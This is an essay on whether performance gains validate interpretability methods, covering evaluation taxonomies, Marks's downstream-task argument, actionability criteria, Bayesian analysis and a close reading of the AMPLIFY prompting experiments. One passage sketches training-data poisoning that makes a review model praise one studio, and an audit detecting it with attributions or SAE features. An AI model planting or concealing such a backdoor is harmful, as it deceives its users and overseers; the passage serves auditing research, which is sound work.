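# Judging interpretability methods by how much they improve model performance

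## What interpretability methods do and how performance became a test of them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained models produce their outputs. Engineers choose a neural network's training procedure, but not what the network learns. Training produces millions or billions of numbers, and reading them does not explain how the network produces its outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. An interpretability method is a procedure meant to close part of that gap.

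Many papers support a new interpretability method by reporting that a model scored higher on some task after researchers used the method's output. Such results are easy to report and compare, but it is much less clear what they prove about the method. That depends first on what kind of statement an interpretability method produces.

### Four kinds of explanation

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of interpretability methods for models that process language, uses the example of a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. One review reads "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama". The review is negative, but the model gives that label a probability of only 0.18, and someone wants to know why it got the review wrong.

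An *attribution* is a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The simplest is the gradient, which measures how far the model's probability would move if the numbers representing each word changed by a tiny amount. A popular alternative, LIME, creates many altered copies of the review (in some versions by hiding words), records the model's answer to each, and fits a small linear model to those answers, whose weights become the scores. If "handsome" gets the highest score, a reader will conclude that this one flattering word misled the network, which is a claim about the network's computation, not about English.

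*Data attribution* estimates how much each training example contributed to the model's behaviour. For this review, it might return a dozen enthusiastic reviews from the training set that call costume dramas handsome. The counterfactual claim is that the model would have answered differently if it had been trained without them. Retraining the model without them would show whether this is true, but doing so for every candidate example takes far too much compute with a large model, so the methods rely on estimates.

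The other two methods work on *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input. Suppose the model can write reviews as well as label them. A researcher records its activations on a hundred warm reviews and a hundred hostile ones, then subtracts the hostile average from the warm average. The difference is a steering vector. *Steering* means adding that vector to the activations while the model runs. If the method works, its reviews become warmer, and the researcher would like to conclude that the model represents warmth along the vector's direction.

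A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active "features". Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were extracting SAE features from models with billions of parameters. To label a feature, a researcher collects the passages on which it is most active. If nearly all of them contain faint praise followed by "but", the researcher might label the feature "backhanded compliment". The label is a hypothesis about what the feature represents on every input, including the enormous number that nobody looked at.

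### Why nobody can simply mark an explanation right or wrong

The film-review model is easy to grade because people have already labelled the reviews. There is no comparable list of the true reasons for a large model's outputs. People use attribution because they don't already know, for example, whether "handsome" misled the network. The textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* states that "there are no ground truths for explanations" and that only simulated data offers something similar.

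Inspecting an explanation does little to show whether it is accurate. Suppose the top-scoring word had been "drama", which seems absurd. Either the model does react to "drama", in which case the explanation is accurate and the model is bad, or it doesn't, and the explanation is bad. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review of how researchers test these methods, stresses that visual inspection cannot separate the two cases. The opposite mistake, probably more common, is to trust an explanation that looks sensible because it matches the observer's idea of the task, even though it may have little to do with the model. The property people want is usually called *faithfulness*, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the model computes.

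This problem occurs in practice. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, ran five attribution methods on three models that predict where certain gene-regulating proteins attach to DNA. The methods disagreed about the same predictions. The average rank correlation between any two methods stayed below 0.4, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Even for the best-matched pair, less than half of the positions in either method's top twenty were in both. Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, since the methods define importance differently. But a biologist who runs only one method gets a confident-looking result and can't tell from it that another method would have given a different one.

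### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers can't grade explanations directly, so they test them indirectly. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted the possible tests into three levels in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) notes that their scheme still shapes current taxonomies.

In application-grounded evaluation, the most demanding level, experts do the real task with the system's help. For example, radiologists might use a program that marks fractures in X-rays and explains its marks, while researchers measure how well the radiologists do. The baseline is an explanation written by another human. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard success here as strong evidence because the experiment directly tests what the system is meant to do.

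Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but gives them a simpler task, so that volunteers without special training can do it. Participants might pick the better of two explanations. They might also see an input and an explanation and have to predict the model's output, or say what change to the input would alter that output. In the prediction task, experimenters score participants against what the model did, whether or not the model was right, so a good explanation can score well even if the model is inaccurate.

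Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. It judges an explanation by a proxy that a computer can calculate, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of words an attribution highlights. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept better prediction as a proxy, but only for a model "that is already proven to be interpretable", which means that somebody has already run the experiments with people. An accuracy gain then means that a kind of model people can understand has become more useful, whereas without those experiments it would show only that the model predicts better.

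Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend that the evaluation match the claim. They compare a mismatch to a paper about reliability that reports only accuracy.

The automatic tests spread anyway, partly because experiments with people take time and money and often need approval from an ethics board. Madsen and colleagues observe that language researchers rarely test explanations in real applications because each test is slow and specific to one setting. Some researchers replace the human participant with a simulated one, which Madsen and colleagues think produces over-optimistic results. Automatic tests also produce a formal quantity, and machine-learning researchers are trained to optimise such quantities.

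There was also a principled reason to want automatic tests. Critics of user studies, whose objections Nauta and colleagues collect, point out that crowd-work platforms pay badly, that results seldom replicate, and that participants favour simple explanations close to what they expected. The last objection is serious because a faithful explanation of a model that relies on something strange will itself look strange, and participants may well prefer a false but familiar one. Experiments with people can show that an explanation is understandable or useful, but they are a poor way to check whether it is true of the model. The automatic tests, however, measured narrow properties, while the advertised uses stayed broad. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe a field in which researchers optimised methods for particular technical scores but promised trust and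 debugging.

### From pictures to accuracy

Early interpretability work was largely manual. Barez and colleagues recount that in the mid-2010s, researchers inspected individual neurons and reported the ones that seemed to track something meaningful, such as quotation marks or the length of a line. Later methods were more systematic, such as training small classifiers to read grammatical information from a layer's activations. Attribution papers changed in a similar way. Their evidence was at first usually a handful of heatmaps that looked right, but as complaints about cherry-picking grew, automatic scores gradually replaced some of the judging by eye.

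Claims that an interpretability method improves accuracy date back to early work on visualizing networks. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced a tool that projects the activity inside an image-recognition network back into pixels, to show which patterns excite each part of it. Zeiler and Fergus applied it to a copy of the network that had won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The pictures showed two faults. The first layer responded to very coarse and very fine detail but hardly to anything in between, and the second layer contained artefacts because the first layer sampled the image in steps that were too large. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and halved the step from 4 to 2. The top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is missing from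 the network's five best guesses, fell from 18.2% to 16.5% for a single network.

This is about as strong as the argument from accuracy gets. The pictures suggested specific defects, the repair addressed them, and new pictures showed that the artefacts had gone. But the experiment had no comparison in which a researcher tried different filter sizes without looking at pictures. The same paper reports that enlarging three of the middle layers reduced the error further, to 16.0%, and that change came from ordinary experiments with layer sizes.

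Zeiler and Fergus justified their tool partly on engineering grounds. They wrote that without understanding how models work, building better ones comes down to trial and error. By 2017, inferring interpretability from usefulness was common enough for Doshi-Velez and Kim to describe it as one of the two standard ways to evaluate a method. If a system proves useful in an application, the reasoning went, "then it must be somehow interpretable". They thought this was reasonable to a point but not rigorous. Some engineers have since gone further and hold that the test of an interpretability method is whether its findings help somebody design a better algorithm, because a real insight into a model should be useful to the people who build models.

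Data attribution methods also came to be tested by model performance. One of the usual tests that Chen and colleagues list is whether a model trained only on the examples that a method ranks as important can recover high accuracy.

The demand has recently become more explicit. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a discussion paper for a meeting of academic and industry researchers, Potts (2025) urged the field to "book some more concrete wins" in improving models and cited the 2013 ImageNet result as a precedent. A position paper, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), argues for judging the research partly by what its explanations enable people to do, though it does not require this of every exploratory study.

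### What papers offer as evidence

Three reviews have counted how researchers validate their methods, and the numbers differ enough to need some care.

Nauta and colleagues read 312 papers that introduced an interpretability method at major computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only selected examples that looked convincing. About 58% reported a quantitative test, and 22% ran a study with people. Fewer than a quarter of those studies involved experts in the relevant field, so about one paper in twenty reached the most demanding of the three levels. The share with quantitative tests rose slowly over the period, while the share with user studies stayed around 20%.

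Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a far lower figure, 0.7%, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, which is another name for much the same field. Of these, 253 had titles or abstracts with terms suggesting tests with people. They read those papers and found that 128 had run such a test. The 0.7% is best treated as a minimum, because the search would miss a paper that mentions its user study in the body but not in the abstract, and the total includes many papers that never proposed a method. Suh and colleagues concede that the search could be off by a factor of ten, but even then the share would be only 7%. The 22% is the better estimate for papers that introduce methods at leading conferences.

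They report that some studies only asked participants whether they found the output explainable, yes or no, while others compared the new method with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors. They also report that papers that propose a method without testing it on people almost always give results on algorithmic performance instead.

Validation is often weak even in genomics, where the explanations are supposed to reveal biology. Zhou and colleagues examined 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025, using a language model to extract the details and checking a sample of 100 by hand, with 98% agreement. Of the papers, 86% used a single interpretability method, nearly half relied on visual inspection to validate the result, and 2.81% ran laboratory experiments. Most presented one to three cases in which the explanation matched known biology, usually without reporting whether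 any others were checked.

### Three experiments that all go by the name of performance

In a paper, evaluating a method "by its effect on performance" can mean any of three different things. The film-review model can illustrate all of them.

A paper may measure how much accuracy a model loses when the words with the highest attribution scores are deleted. A steep fall counts in favour of the attribution, since it suggests that the model was using those words. Zeiler and Fergus did an early version of this when they slid a grey square across photographs and watched the probability of the correct label drop as the square covered the object. The test doesn't change the model, and the lower score matters only as evidence about the attribution. Removal tests have their own technical problems, chiefly that a review with words deleted may be unlike anything the model saw in training, but they are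 at least designed to measure faithfulness.

Researchers may instead measure the accuracy *gained* when they put the highlighted words into the model's instructions, or retrain the model to attend to them, and it labels more reviews correctly. This is the performance gain proper. The higher score belongs to the new system, and the explanation was one part of what changed. Nauta and colleagues leave the explained model's accuracy out of their measures of explanation quality for a related reason, because when the model and the explanation are separate, the model's accuracy is not directly related to the explanation's quality. Yet their catalogue includes a paper that measured how much adding explanations improved a model's predictions, and they classify this as a variation on *fidelity*, the agreement between an explanation's output and the model's. A reader who skims the literature could easily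 mistake such a gain for a measurement of faithfulness.

The remaining possibility is success on a *safety task*. Suppose a saboteur has slipped reviews into the training set so that the model praises anything from one studio. Researchers give an auditor the attributions and record whether the auditor finds the studio's name. This score does not include ordinary accuracy. If few of the test reviews mention the studio, repairing the fault will hardly change accuracy, and a method that raised accuracy by two points might not help the auditor find the fault at all.

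In practice, too, interpretability work can improve models without making them safer. In August 2025, Potts listed several cases in which it had led to better models and thought the list could be very long, but had no success story to cite on safety.

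## Stating what a performance gain is meant to prove

Suppose the film-review model's accuracy rises from 80% to 84% after researchers add the words with the highest attribution scores to its instructions. They could cite this gain as evidence that the method is useful, that its explanations are faithful, that it has revealed something important, or that they now understand the model. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs different evidence.

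### Four claims and what each would need

Usefulness is the easiest claim to establish. The researchers have to show that people who want accurate labels do better with the method than with what they would otherwise use, after accounting for the cost of both. They don't have to show that the attributions are true. Even if the extra words help only because they make the model process the review twice, the method is still useful to a studio that wants its reviews sorted.

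The gain is measured on the changed system, so interventions on the original model give better evidence of faithfulness. Barez and colleagues would ask whether the components a method identifies are necessary for the behaviour, sufficient for it and specific to it.

Even a successful intervention supports less than people tend to read into it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) considers a chat model that refuses harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, an observer can read refusal off that layer, but the layer may not compute it. If changing the activations makes the model refuse, the change works under the conditions tested. It doesn't follow that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the change will still work against a new kind of attack. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability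 in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites a case in which replacing some activations caused the model to produce the expected output, but through normally dormant components rather than its usual route.

An explanation can also be accurate but trivial, so its importance needs separate evidence. The researchers would have to show that the words they found account for a good share of the model's mistakes, or that the same finding helps with other models and problems.

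Understanding is the most ambitious of the four claims. People who understand a model should be able to predict what it will do in conditions they haven't tried. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) uses the example of how a translation model handles gender. The model could be relying on professions or using gender directly. Both explanations hold up when researchers repeat the analysis, and they differ only in their predictions about unfamiliar inputs. The four-point gain on film reviews involves no such prediction. It also doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour the highlighted words explain, which Barez and colleagues treat as a separate question of completeness.

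So the gain tests usefulness directly and bears on the other three claims only through some further argument.

### Solving a problem that nobody else can solve

Samuel Marks, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known argument of this kind. He worries that some interpretability findings may be illusory, like the attribution heatmaps that turned out to look just as convincing on untrained networks. Others may be real but unimportant. For example, he imagines discovering that a rounding quirk makes a model's internal vector for one phrase a thousandth of a percent too long, which would be true but useless.

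Marks proposes using the insight on a *downstream task*, one whose goal can be stated without mentioning interpretability. Making a model more honest qualifies, but finding the components behind its honesty does not. If researchers can use their insight to solve a downstream problem, even a toy one, that nobody else can solve under the same conditions, Marks takes this as evidence that the insight is neither illusory nor trivial. An illusory insight should fail when somebody relies on it, and a trivial one should give no advantage. He also argues that downstream tasks are practical because they are available from the start, whereas researchers usually devise controls for a new kind of claim only after people have started making it.

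I think this argument depends mostly on the words "nobody else". If a cruder method does equally well, a true insight is no longer needed to explain the success. Marks acknowledged this about his own work when he learned that deleting gendered words rivalled his method for removing a gender cue from a classifier. Beating rival methods shows that a method does something special, but its explanation may still have nothing to do with the gain. Replacing the explanation with a meaningless one tests this. For example, a steering vector for honesty might beat every prompt and every form of retraining only because any vector of that length would disrupt the model's usual behavior. A random vector would test that possibility, but it may never be included in the comparison because nobody would seriously propose it as a way to make models honest.

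Marks illustrated his position with imaginary conversations in 1955 between Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, and the head of the telephone company AT&T. Shannon tries justifying his work by saying that it is interesting, that it answers questions within information theory, or that it solves problems nobody else can solve. Marks prefers the last justification. A commenter disagreed, arguing that information theory proved useful far outside its original domain and that its elegance was the best predictor of this. Marks replied that a single real application is stronger evidence of broad usefulness than elegance, since mathematics is full of elegant structures with no known use. He conceded that after some number of applications, one more would be weaker evidence than elegance, but he thought the first was very likely stronger.

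Marks seems right about the first application, but the exchange is only about how to predict whether an idea will matter. Shannon's theorems were already proved, whereas it is usually uncertain whether an interpretability finding is true.

Other researchers find the whole standard too demanding. One objects that, under it, Darwin would have earned no credit until somebody used his theory to breed better crops. This objection is stronger against people who would make applications the only measure of progress than against Marks, who says that more researchers, though not all, should attempt such demonstrations.

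### Actionability

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* proposes a similar idea for the whole field. It defines interpretability work as actionable if it produces insights about a model that "inform or guide actions toward non-interpretability objectives". An action here is a decision that people make in response to the insight and would not have made otherwise. If engineers were going to retrain the film-review model anyway, an explanation that supported their plan would not count.

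Actionability varies along two dimensions. *Concreteness* is how precisely the researchers specify the action, from a remark that the findings could inform safety research to full implementation details. *Validation* is how well they have tested whether the action works. A paper can be concrete but poorly validated, for example when it describes a detailed procedure that nobody has tried.

The criteria depend on who is supposed to act. When developers change a model's outputs, the paper asks for four things:

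- The method should beat standard alternatives such as prompting or retraining, instead of only beating other interpretability methods.
- Intervening on the components it identifies should produce the predicted change. Somebody who claims to have found how a model sorts a list should be able to make it swap two chosen items.
- The finding should carry over to other random seeds, inputs, architectures and model sizes.
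- The intervention should leave unrelated behaviour alone, so that changing a review's tone doesn't change its facts.

When people use explanations to decide whether to rely on a model, the criteria are whether those people perform better and understand the explanations, and whether the explanations stay stable when little has changed. For policy, the test is whether regulators and safety teams gain options they can use, such as an audit that costs less than suspending a system.

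The paper accepts that exploratory work has value. It describes some early studies as imperative for the field even though they gave no concrete recommendation. One example is an analysis of certain layers as a kind of memory, which later researchers built on to edit what models know. The paper also cites, without dispute, David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet say which techniques will prove useful. It criticises the field's incentives, because papers can be accepted for novelty alone while reviewers may dismiss a working application as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

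This is a sensible guide to what researchers should report, but it is less clear as a theory of evidence. The paper suggests that grounding findings in real actions helps show that they reflect genuine model behaviour, which is close to Marks's argument. But the definition doesn't require the insight to be true, and a mistaken explanation can lead an engineer to a good decision. Faithfulness is a later criterion with its own tests. A paper that meets the first criterion on the list but ignores faithfulness has shown little more than that its method is useful.

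### What an explanation is worth to a decision-maker

There is a way to make usefulness exact. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, treat an explanation as information for somebody who has to choose an action without knowing the true state of the world. Write *s* for the state, *a* for the action and *u(a, s)* for the payoff. A perfectly rational agent who knows only how common each state is will pick the action with the best average payoff and score

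R_∅ = max over *a* of E[*u(a, s)*].

If the agent also sees the features of each case, X, it can pick the best action case by case. Its expected score is then

R_X = E over *x* of ( max over *a* of E[*u(a, s)* | X = *x*] ).

R_X is the upper bound on how well anyone working from the same information can do on average, with or without an explanation. Guo and colleagues call the difference, R_X − R_∅, the theoretic value of explanation.

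Suppose half of all reviews are fake and a moderator earns one point for each correct verdict, so guessing scores 0.5 on average. If the best possible reading of each review's text would score 0.8, the theoretic value is the gain over guessing, 0.3, and no explanation can raise the moderator's average above 0.8. If the best possible reading would score only 0.52, researchers should find another task, because even an excellent explanation could barely improve the score.

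Guo and colleagues also prove that explanations are worth nothing to a perfectly rational agent. An explanation is computed from the input and the model's output, so an agent who has both and can extract everything they contain learns nothing new from it. Explanations help people because people can't extract all of that information themselves. Researchers measure how much an explanation helps people, called its *behavioural value*, by randomly giving it to some participants and withholding it from others.

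Guo and colleagues apply this to two earlier experiments with people. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heatmaps highlighting the words most important to a classifier raised participants' accuracy by 10 percentage points. Heatmaps highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap. The random heatmaps helped even though they explained nothing, which illustrates that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. In the other experiment, participants judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations made almost no difference. The calculations suggest this was because the explanations contained little relevant information that the participants' own judgements hadn't already captured.

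Guo and colleagues use a small audit as their interpretability example. They trained two language models, one with toxic comments in its training data and one without, and asked a judge to decide which one had produced a given text. The judge was another language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for a human. It saw the prompt and the reply, and in some conditions also descriptions of the one to five most important SAE features. In theory, three features held nearly all the useful information, and more added no further benefit. In practice, the judge's accuracy did not improve with one or two features, and rose by 2 points with three, 3 with four and 4 with five. They conclude that the judge left much of the available information unused.

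This is a good way to report a gain, because 4 points mean little until one knows how many were available. But the experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about SAEs. The instructions told the judge to act as a security analyst only when it also received the features, so the features may not account for all of the gain. The experiment also had no condition with random feature descriptions, and the hotel-review result suggests that one would have been useful.

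The upper bound also needs care in audits. It assumes that the explanation follows from the input and the output alone. Here the unknown state is which model is running, and features read from a model's activations may reveal something about it that no prompt or reply contains. This is exactly what auditors hope for. The safe ceiling for an audit is therefore the best score achievable with everything the auditor sees, *including* the explanation. (The procedure that Guo and colleagues use for their estimates sorts inputs within groups that share an explanation, so the ceiling they calculate may be closer to this one.)

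Guo and colleagues deliberately leave faithfulness out of their framework. They hold that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve human understanding. Inferring faithfulness from a gain requires a different calculation.

### How much a gain should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule gives that calculation. It takes a reader's confidence in a claim before seeing a result, the chance of the result if the claim is right, and the chance of the result if the claim is wrong, and gives the confidence the reader should have afterwards. The numbers below are invented.

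Say a reader gives a new insight a 30% chance of being right. If it is right, a gain is 60% likely. If it is wrong, a gain is still 40% likely, because the extra text, the extra tuning or plain luck might produce one. After seeing a gain, the reader's confidence should be

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 0.39.

The experiment worked, and the insight is still more likely wrong than right.

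Suppose the researchers add a control and count the result as a success only if the real explanation clearly beats a scrambled one. This stricter test lowers the chance of success to 40% for a correct insight and much further, to 5%, for a wrong one.

| Result | Chance if the insight is right | Chance if it is wrong | Confidence afterwards (from 0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, no control | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
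| Gain over a control | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| No gain, no control | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| No gain over a control | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.21 |

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two chances, which is 1.5 without the control and 8 with it. So a bigger gain isn't automatically better evidence. A rise of ten points supports the insight more than a rise of four only if wrong insights rarely produce rises of ten.

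Selective reporting weakens the evidence further. If researchers try five unrelated tasks without a control and publish whichever one shows a gain, a correct insight will produce at least one gain 99% of the time, and a wrong one will do so 92% of the time. A reader who knows this should raise their probability that the insight is correct from 0.30 to only about 0.32.

### Whether success is a sign of truth

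Philosophers of science have long had a similar dispute. Defenders of the "no-miracles" argument say that our best theories predict so well that it would be a miracle if they weren't at least roughly true. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, compare this to a familiar mistake about medical tests. A test might detect every case of a disease but also give a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. If one person in a thousand has the disease, about 51 in a thousand will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. Similarly, success may be an excellent test for truth, but if true theories are rare, most successful ones will still be false.

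Nobody knows what share of proposed interpretability insights are right, either. If it is 5% instead of 30%, even the controlled result in the table raises the probability that an insight is right to only 0.30. Magnus and Callender add that the theories in a mature science are a biased sample, since scientists kept them partly because they succeeded. Published interpretability methods presumably went through a similar filter. Magnus and Callender also point out that whether a patient eventually shows symptoms settles whether a positive test was right, while nothing comparable settles whether a theory is true. Interpretability researchers do have a way to check, because they can train a model with a known quirk and see whether a method finds it.

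The main argument on the other side comes from history. The philosopher Larry Laudan listed theories that worked well for long periods but turned out to be false, including the theories that heat is a fluid called caloric and that light travels through an ether. Laudan suggested there were half a dozen such cases for every successful theory whose entities we still believe in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* objects that it is hard to say where this ratio comes from, or even how to count theories.

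Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos separately developed the more interesting reply, that a theory's success supports only the parts of the theory that produced it. Physicists kept Augustin-Jean Fresnel's equations for reflected light after abandoning the ether because the equations had produced the theory's success. Critics such as Kyle Stanford answer that it is suspiciously easy to identify the parts responsible for a success once we already know which parts later theories kept.

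This reply applies well to interpretability. When the steering vector for warmth works, the success supports the claim that adding it makes reviews warmer. The further claim that the model *represents warmth* along that direction may, like the ether, have contributed nothing to the success. Researchers can often test this without waiting for hindsight, by changing one part of the explanation and rerunning the experiment.

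### Why a missing gain proves little

In the table, a failed experiment lowers the reader's probability that the insight is correct from 0.30 to 0.22, or to 0.21 if the experiment had a control. The control makes success much more informative but failure hardly more so, because even a correct insight fails the stricter test 60% of the time.

A true insight might produce no gain for several reasons. The task may have no room for improvement, which researchers can check in advance by estimating R_X − R_∅. The people or models who receive the explanation may fail to use it, as the judge did in the toxicity audit. Or the insight may be irrelevant to the score. For example, someone could correctly discover how the film-review model recognises directors' names without improving its accuracy.

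Marks gives a more systematic reason in a later post, *principles for picking practical interpretability projects*. Ordinary machine learning is very good at fixing faults that show up in a model's outputs, such as flattery of users or weak resistance to prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, because engineers can collect examples of the fault and train against them. Marks expects standard methods to win on these problems even when the interpretability is sound. He expects interpretability to have a better chance where something blocks the usual approach. For example, if every pneumonia X-ray in a training set came from one hospital and every healthy X-ray from another, a model could learn to recognise hospitals instead of disease. If an interpretability method loses to retraining on a flattery benchmark, the loss may show only that the researchers chose a task where nobody should have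 expected it to win.

Somebody could use this defence to excuse any number of failures. With the same invented numbers, five failures on five unrelated tasks would lower the reader's probability from 0.30 to about 0.05. The failures may share a cause, such as a badly trained SAE, which would make them weaker evidence than five independent failures. But a researcher who blames the task each time should at some point be able to name, in advance, a task on which the method ought to succeed.

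## Checking gains from attributions used in prompts and in training

The film-review experiment, in which researchers add high-scoring words to a model's instructions, closely resembles a real one. *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models* (Krishna, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduced AMPLIFY, a procedure that puts attribution keywords into a prompt. The models used are now several generations old, but the paper reported enough variations to make the experiment worth examining in detail.

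### A prompt built from another model's attributions

A large language model can often learn a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, a technique known as few-shot prompting. AMPLIFY uses four steps to change which examples go into the prompt and add a sentence to each.

1. The researchers choose a small *proxy model*, GPT-2 or BERT, with 110 to 125 million parameters. They need a proxy because users of large commercial models often have no access to the gradients, and because computing gradients for a model with over a hundred billion parameters is expensive.
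2. They collect practice questions that the large model answered wrongly, and rank them by how confidently the proxy gets them wrong as well. The score is the proxy's probability for its wrong answer minus its probability for the right one. The questions with the highest scores become the examples.
3. They compute how strongly each word in an example pushes the proxy towards the correct answer. The default method multiplies the gradient for each word by the numbers that represent the word. They keep the five words with the highest scores.
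4. They write the prompt. Each example has the question, a sentence naming the five words as important clues, and the correct answer.

The new question comes last, without keywords. The large model imitates the examples by naming keywords of its own before it answers. The method computes no attribution for this question, which is the one that is scored.

Krishna and colleagues tested AMPLIFY on seven tasks, including spotting sarcasm, judging what caused an event and classifying translation errors. GPT-3.5 averaged 60.8% with ordinary few-shot prompts, 62.9% when the examples included step-by-step reasoning written by people, and 72.7% with AMPLIFY.

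But the attributions describe GPT-2, and the model that improved is GPT-3.5. The gain therefore can't show that anyone has explained GPT-3.5 faithfully, because nobody computed attributions for it. GPT-2 was also bad at these tasks. On Snarks, where the model has to pick out the sarcastic sentence and guessing gives 50%, GPT-2 scored 38.8% before training on the task and 47.2% after it. Yet when the untrained GPT-2 supplied the keywords, GPT-3.5 scored 88.8% on Snarks, up from 75.0% with ordinary prompts. (The Snarks scores move in steps of about 2.8 points, as they would on a test of 36 questions, so this is probably a difference of five questions.)

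Krishna and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 understands language well enough to give useful explanations despite this. That is possible, but it would be surprising if an accurate account of how a model fails to detect sarcasm helped with detecting it. The procedure also favours examples that GPT-2 got wrong and computes attributions for the correct label, so the keywords often support an answer that GPT-2 didn't give.

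### How much of the gain came with the examples

AMPLIFY differs from an ordinary prompt in both its examples and its keywords. These are the average scores for GPT-3.5:

| How the examples were chosen | Source of the keywords | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary few-shot examples | None | 60.8% |
| At random | Tuned GPT-2 | 62.0% |
| Proxy least confidently wrong | Tuned GPT-2 | 69.8% |
| Most faithful explanations | Tuned GPT-2 | 69.7% |
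| Proxy most confidently wrong (AMPLIFY) | Tuned GPT-2 | 72.7% |
| Proxy most confidently wrong | Untuned GPT-2 | 65.4% |
| Proxy most confidently wrong | None | Not reported |

The full gain is 11.9 points. When the keywords are kept but the examples are chosen at random, only 1.2 points remain. The other 10.7 points, about 90% of the gain, depend on how the examples were chosen. For the older GPT-3, 7.9 of the 10.4 points gained, about three quarters, depend on this choice.

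This doesn't quite show that the examples caused 90% of the gain, because keywords might help only when they accompany instructive examples. A run with the same selected examples and no keywords would separate the two effects, but neither the paper nor its appendix reports one. If GPT-3.5 scored 72% in that run, the keywords would add almost nothing, whereas a score of 61% would mean they are essential, though only in combination with the right examples. The table is compatible with either result. The run would have been easy to do, since it only requires deleting one sentence from each example.

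The random row is a little strange, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 90%. Krishna and colleagues describe the random examples as coming from the same pool of mistakes as the others, so they should be a mixture of high-confidence and low-confidence ones. But examples from either extreme do at least 7.8 points better than the random ones. Perhaps middling examples are the worst, or perhaps the random ones came from a different pool.

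If the keywords worked because they were accurate, the examples with the most faithful explanations should have done best, but they came out 3 points below the default. This counts against this explanation but isn't decisive, because choosing by faithfulness also changes the examples, and the metric measures faithfulness to GPT-2. The result for the untuned proxy is ambiguous for a similar reason, because tuning GPT-2 changes the keywords but also changes which mistakes GPT-2 makes confidently, and so which examples go into the prompt.

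Krishna and colleagues mainly claim that attributions are useful for raising accuracy, not that they reveal how GPT-3.5 works. But testing even that claim requires the missing run, because if the examples alone produce the gain, a user can skip the attributions.

### Random keywords, and keywords the model names itself

*Self-AMPLIFY* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2024) computes attributions for the model being prompted instead of a proxy. This is practical with small models, and the paper uses models with at most 7 billion parameters. It also reports results for plain prompts separately for each way of choosing examples, which nearly provides the run missing from AMPLIFY.

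With one of these models, Mistral-7B, prompts with keywords from the DeepLift attribution method beat plain prompts by an average of 7.5 points across ten combinations of task and selection rule. Most of this gain came from two tasks with fewer than forty test questions each. On the three tasks with about 300 questions, the average gain was 1.8 points. Each figure comes from a single run.

As a control, they replaced the keywords with random ones and repeated the experiment ten times on Mistral-7B. Random keywords gave an average accuracy of 54.6%, while keywords from two attribution methods, KernelSHAP and DeepLift, gave 57.5% and 57.7%. They also showed the model each example with its correct answer and asked it to name the most important words. Using those words as the keywords gave 57.6%.

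Random keywords came last in nine of the ten combinations, so the gap of 3 points is probably real, and it matters somewhat which words the prompt names. But the attributions did no better than the model's own list. A model that has seen a question and its answer can list sensible words even if those words played no part in its computation. The simplest explanation for the gap is that all three methods tend to pick words relevant to the question. Bhan and colleagues say they did not assess the quality of the explanations and advise caution in interpreting them. The repeated experiment also had no plain prompts, so it doesn't show how much even random keywords might add.

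Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, though with written explanations instead of keywords. They tested four models on six benchmarks, using prompts with and without explanations. Each prompt had six examples, drawn at random from questions the model had got wrong. Average accuracy was 68.6% without explanations and 70.6% with explanations that each model had written itself. This gain depended on one benchmark, about evaluating logical expressions, where accuracy rose from 67.1% to 87.7%. On four of the other five benchmarks, the model's own explanations lowered accuracy.

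Explanations by GPT-4o-mini did much better, at 77.0%, even though they were the least likely to be faithful. For three of the four models, a different model wrote them, so they can't describe how the model under test reaches its answers.

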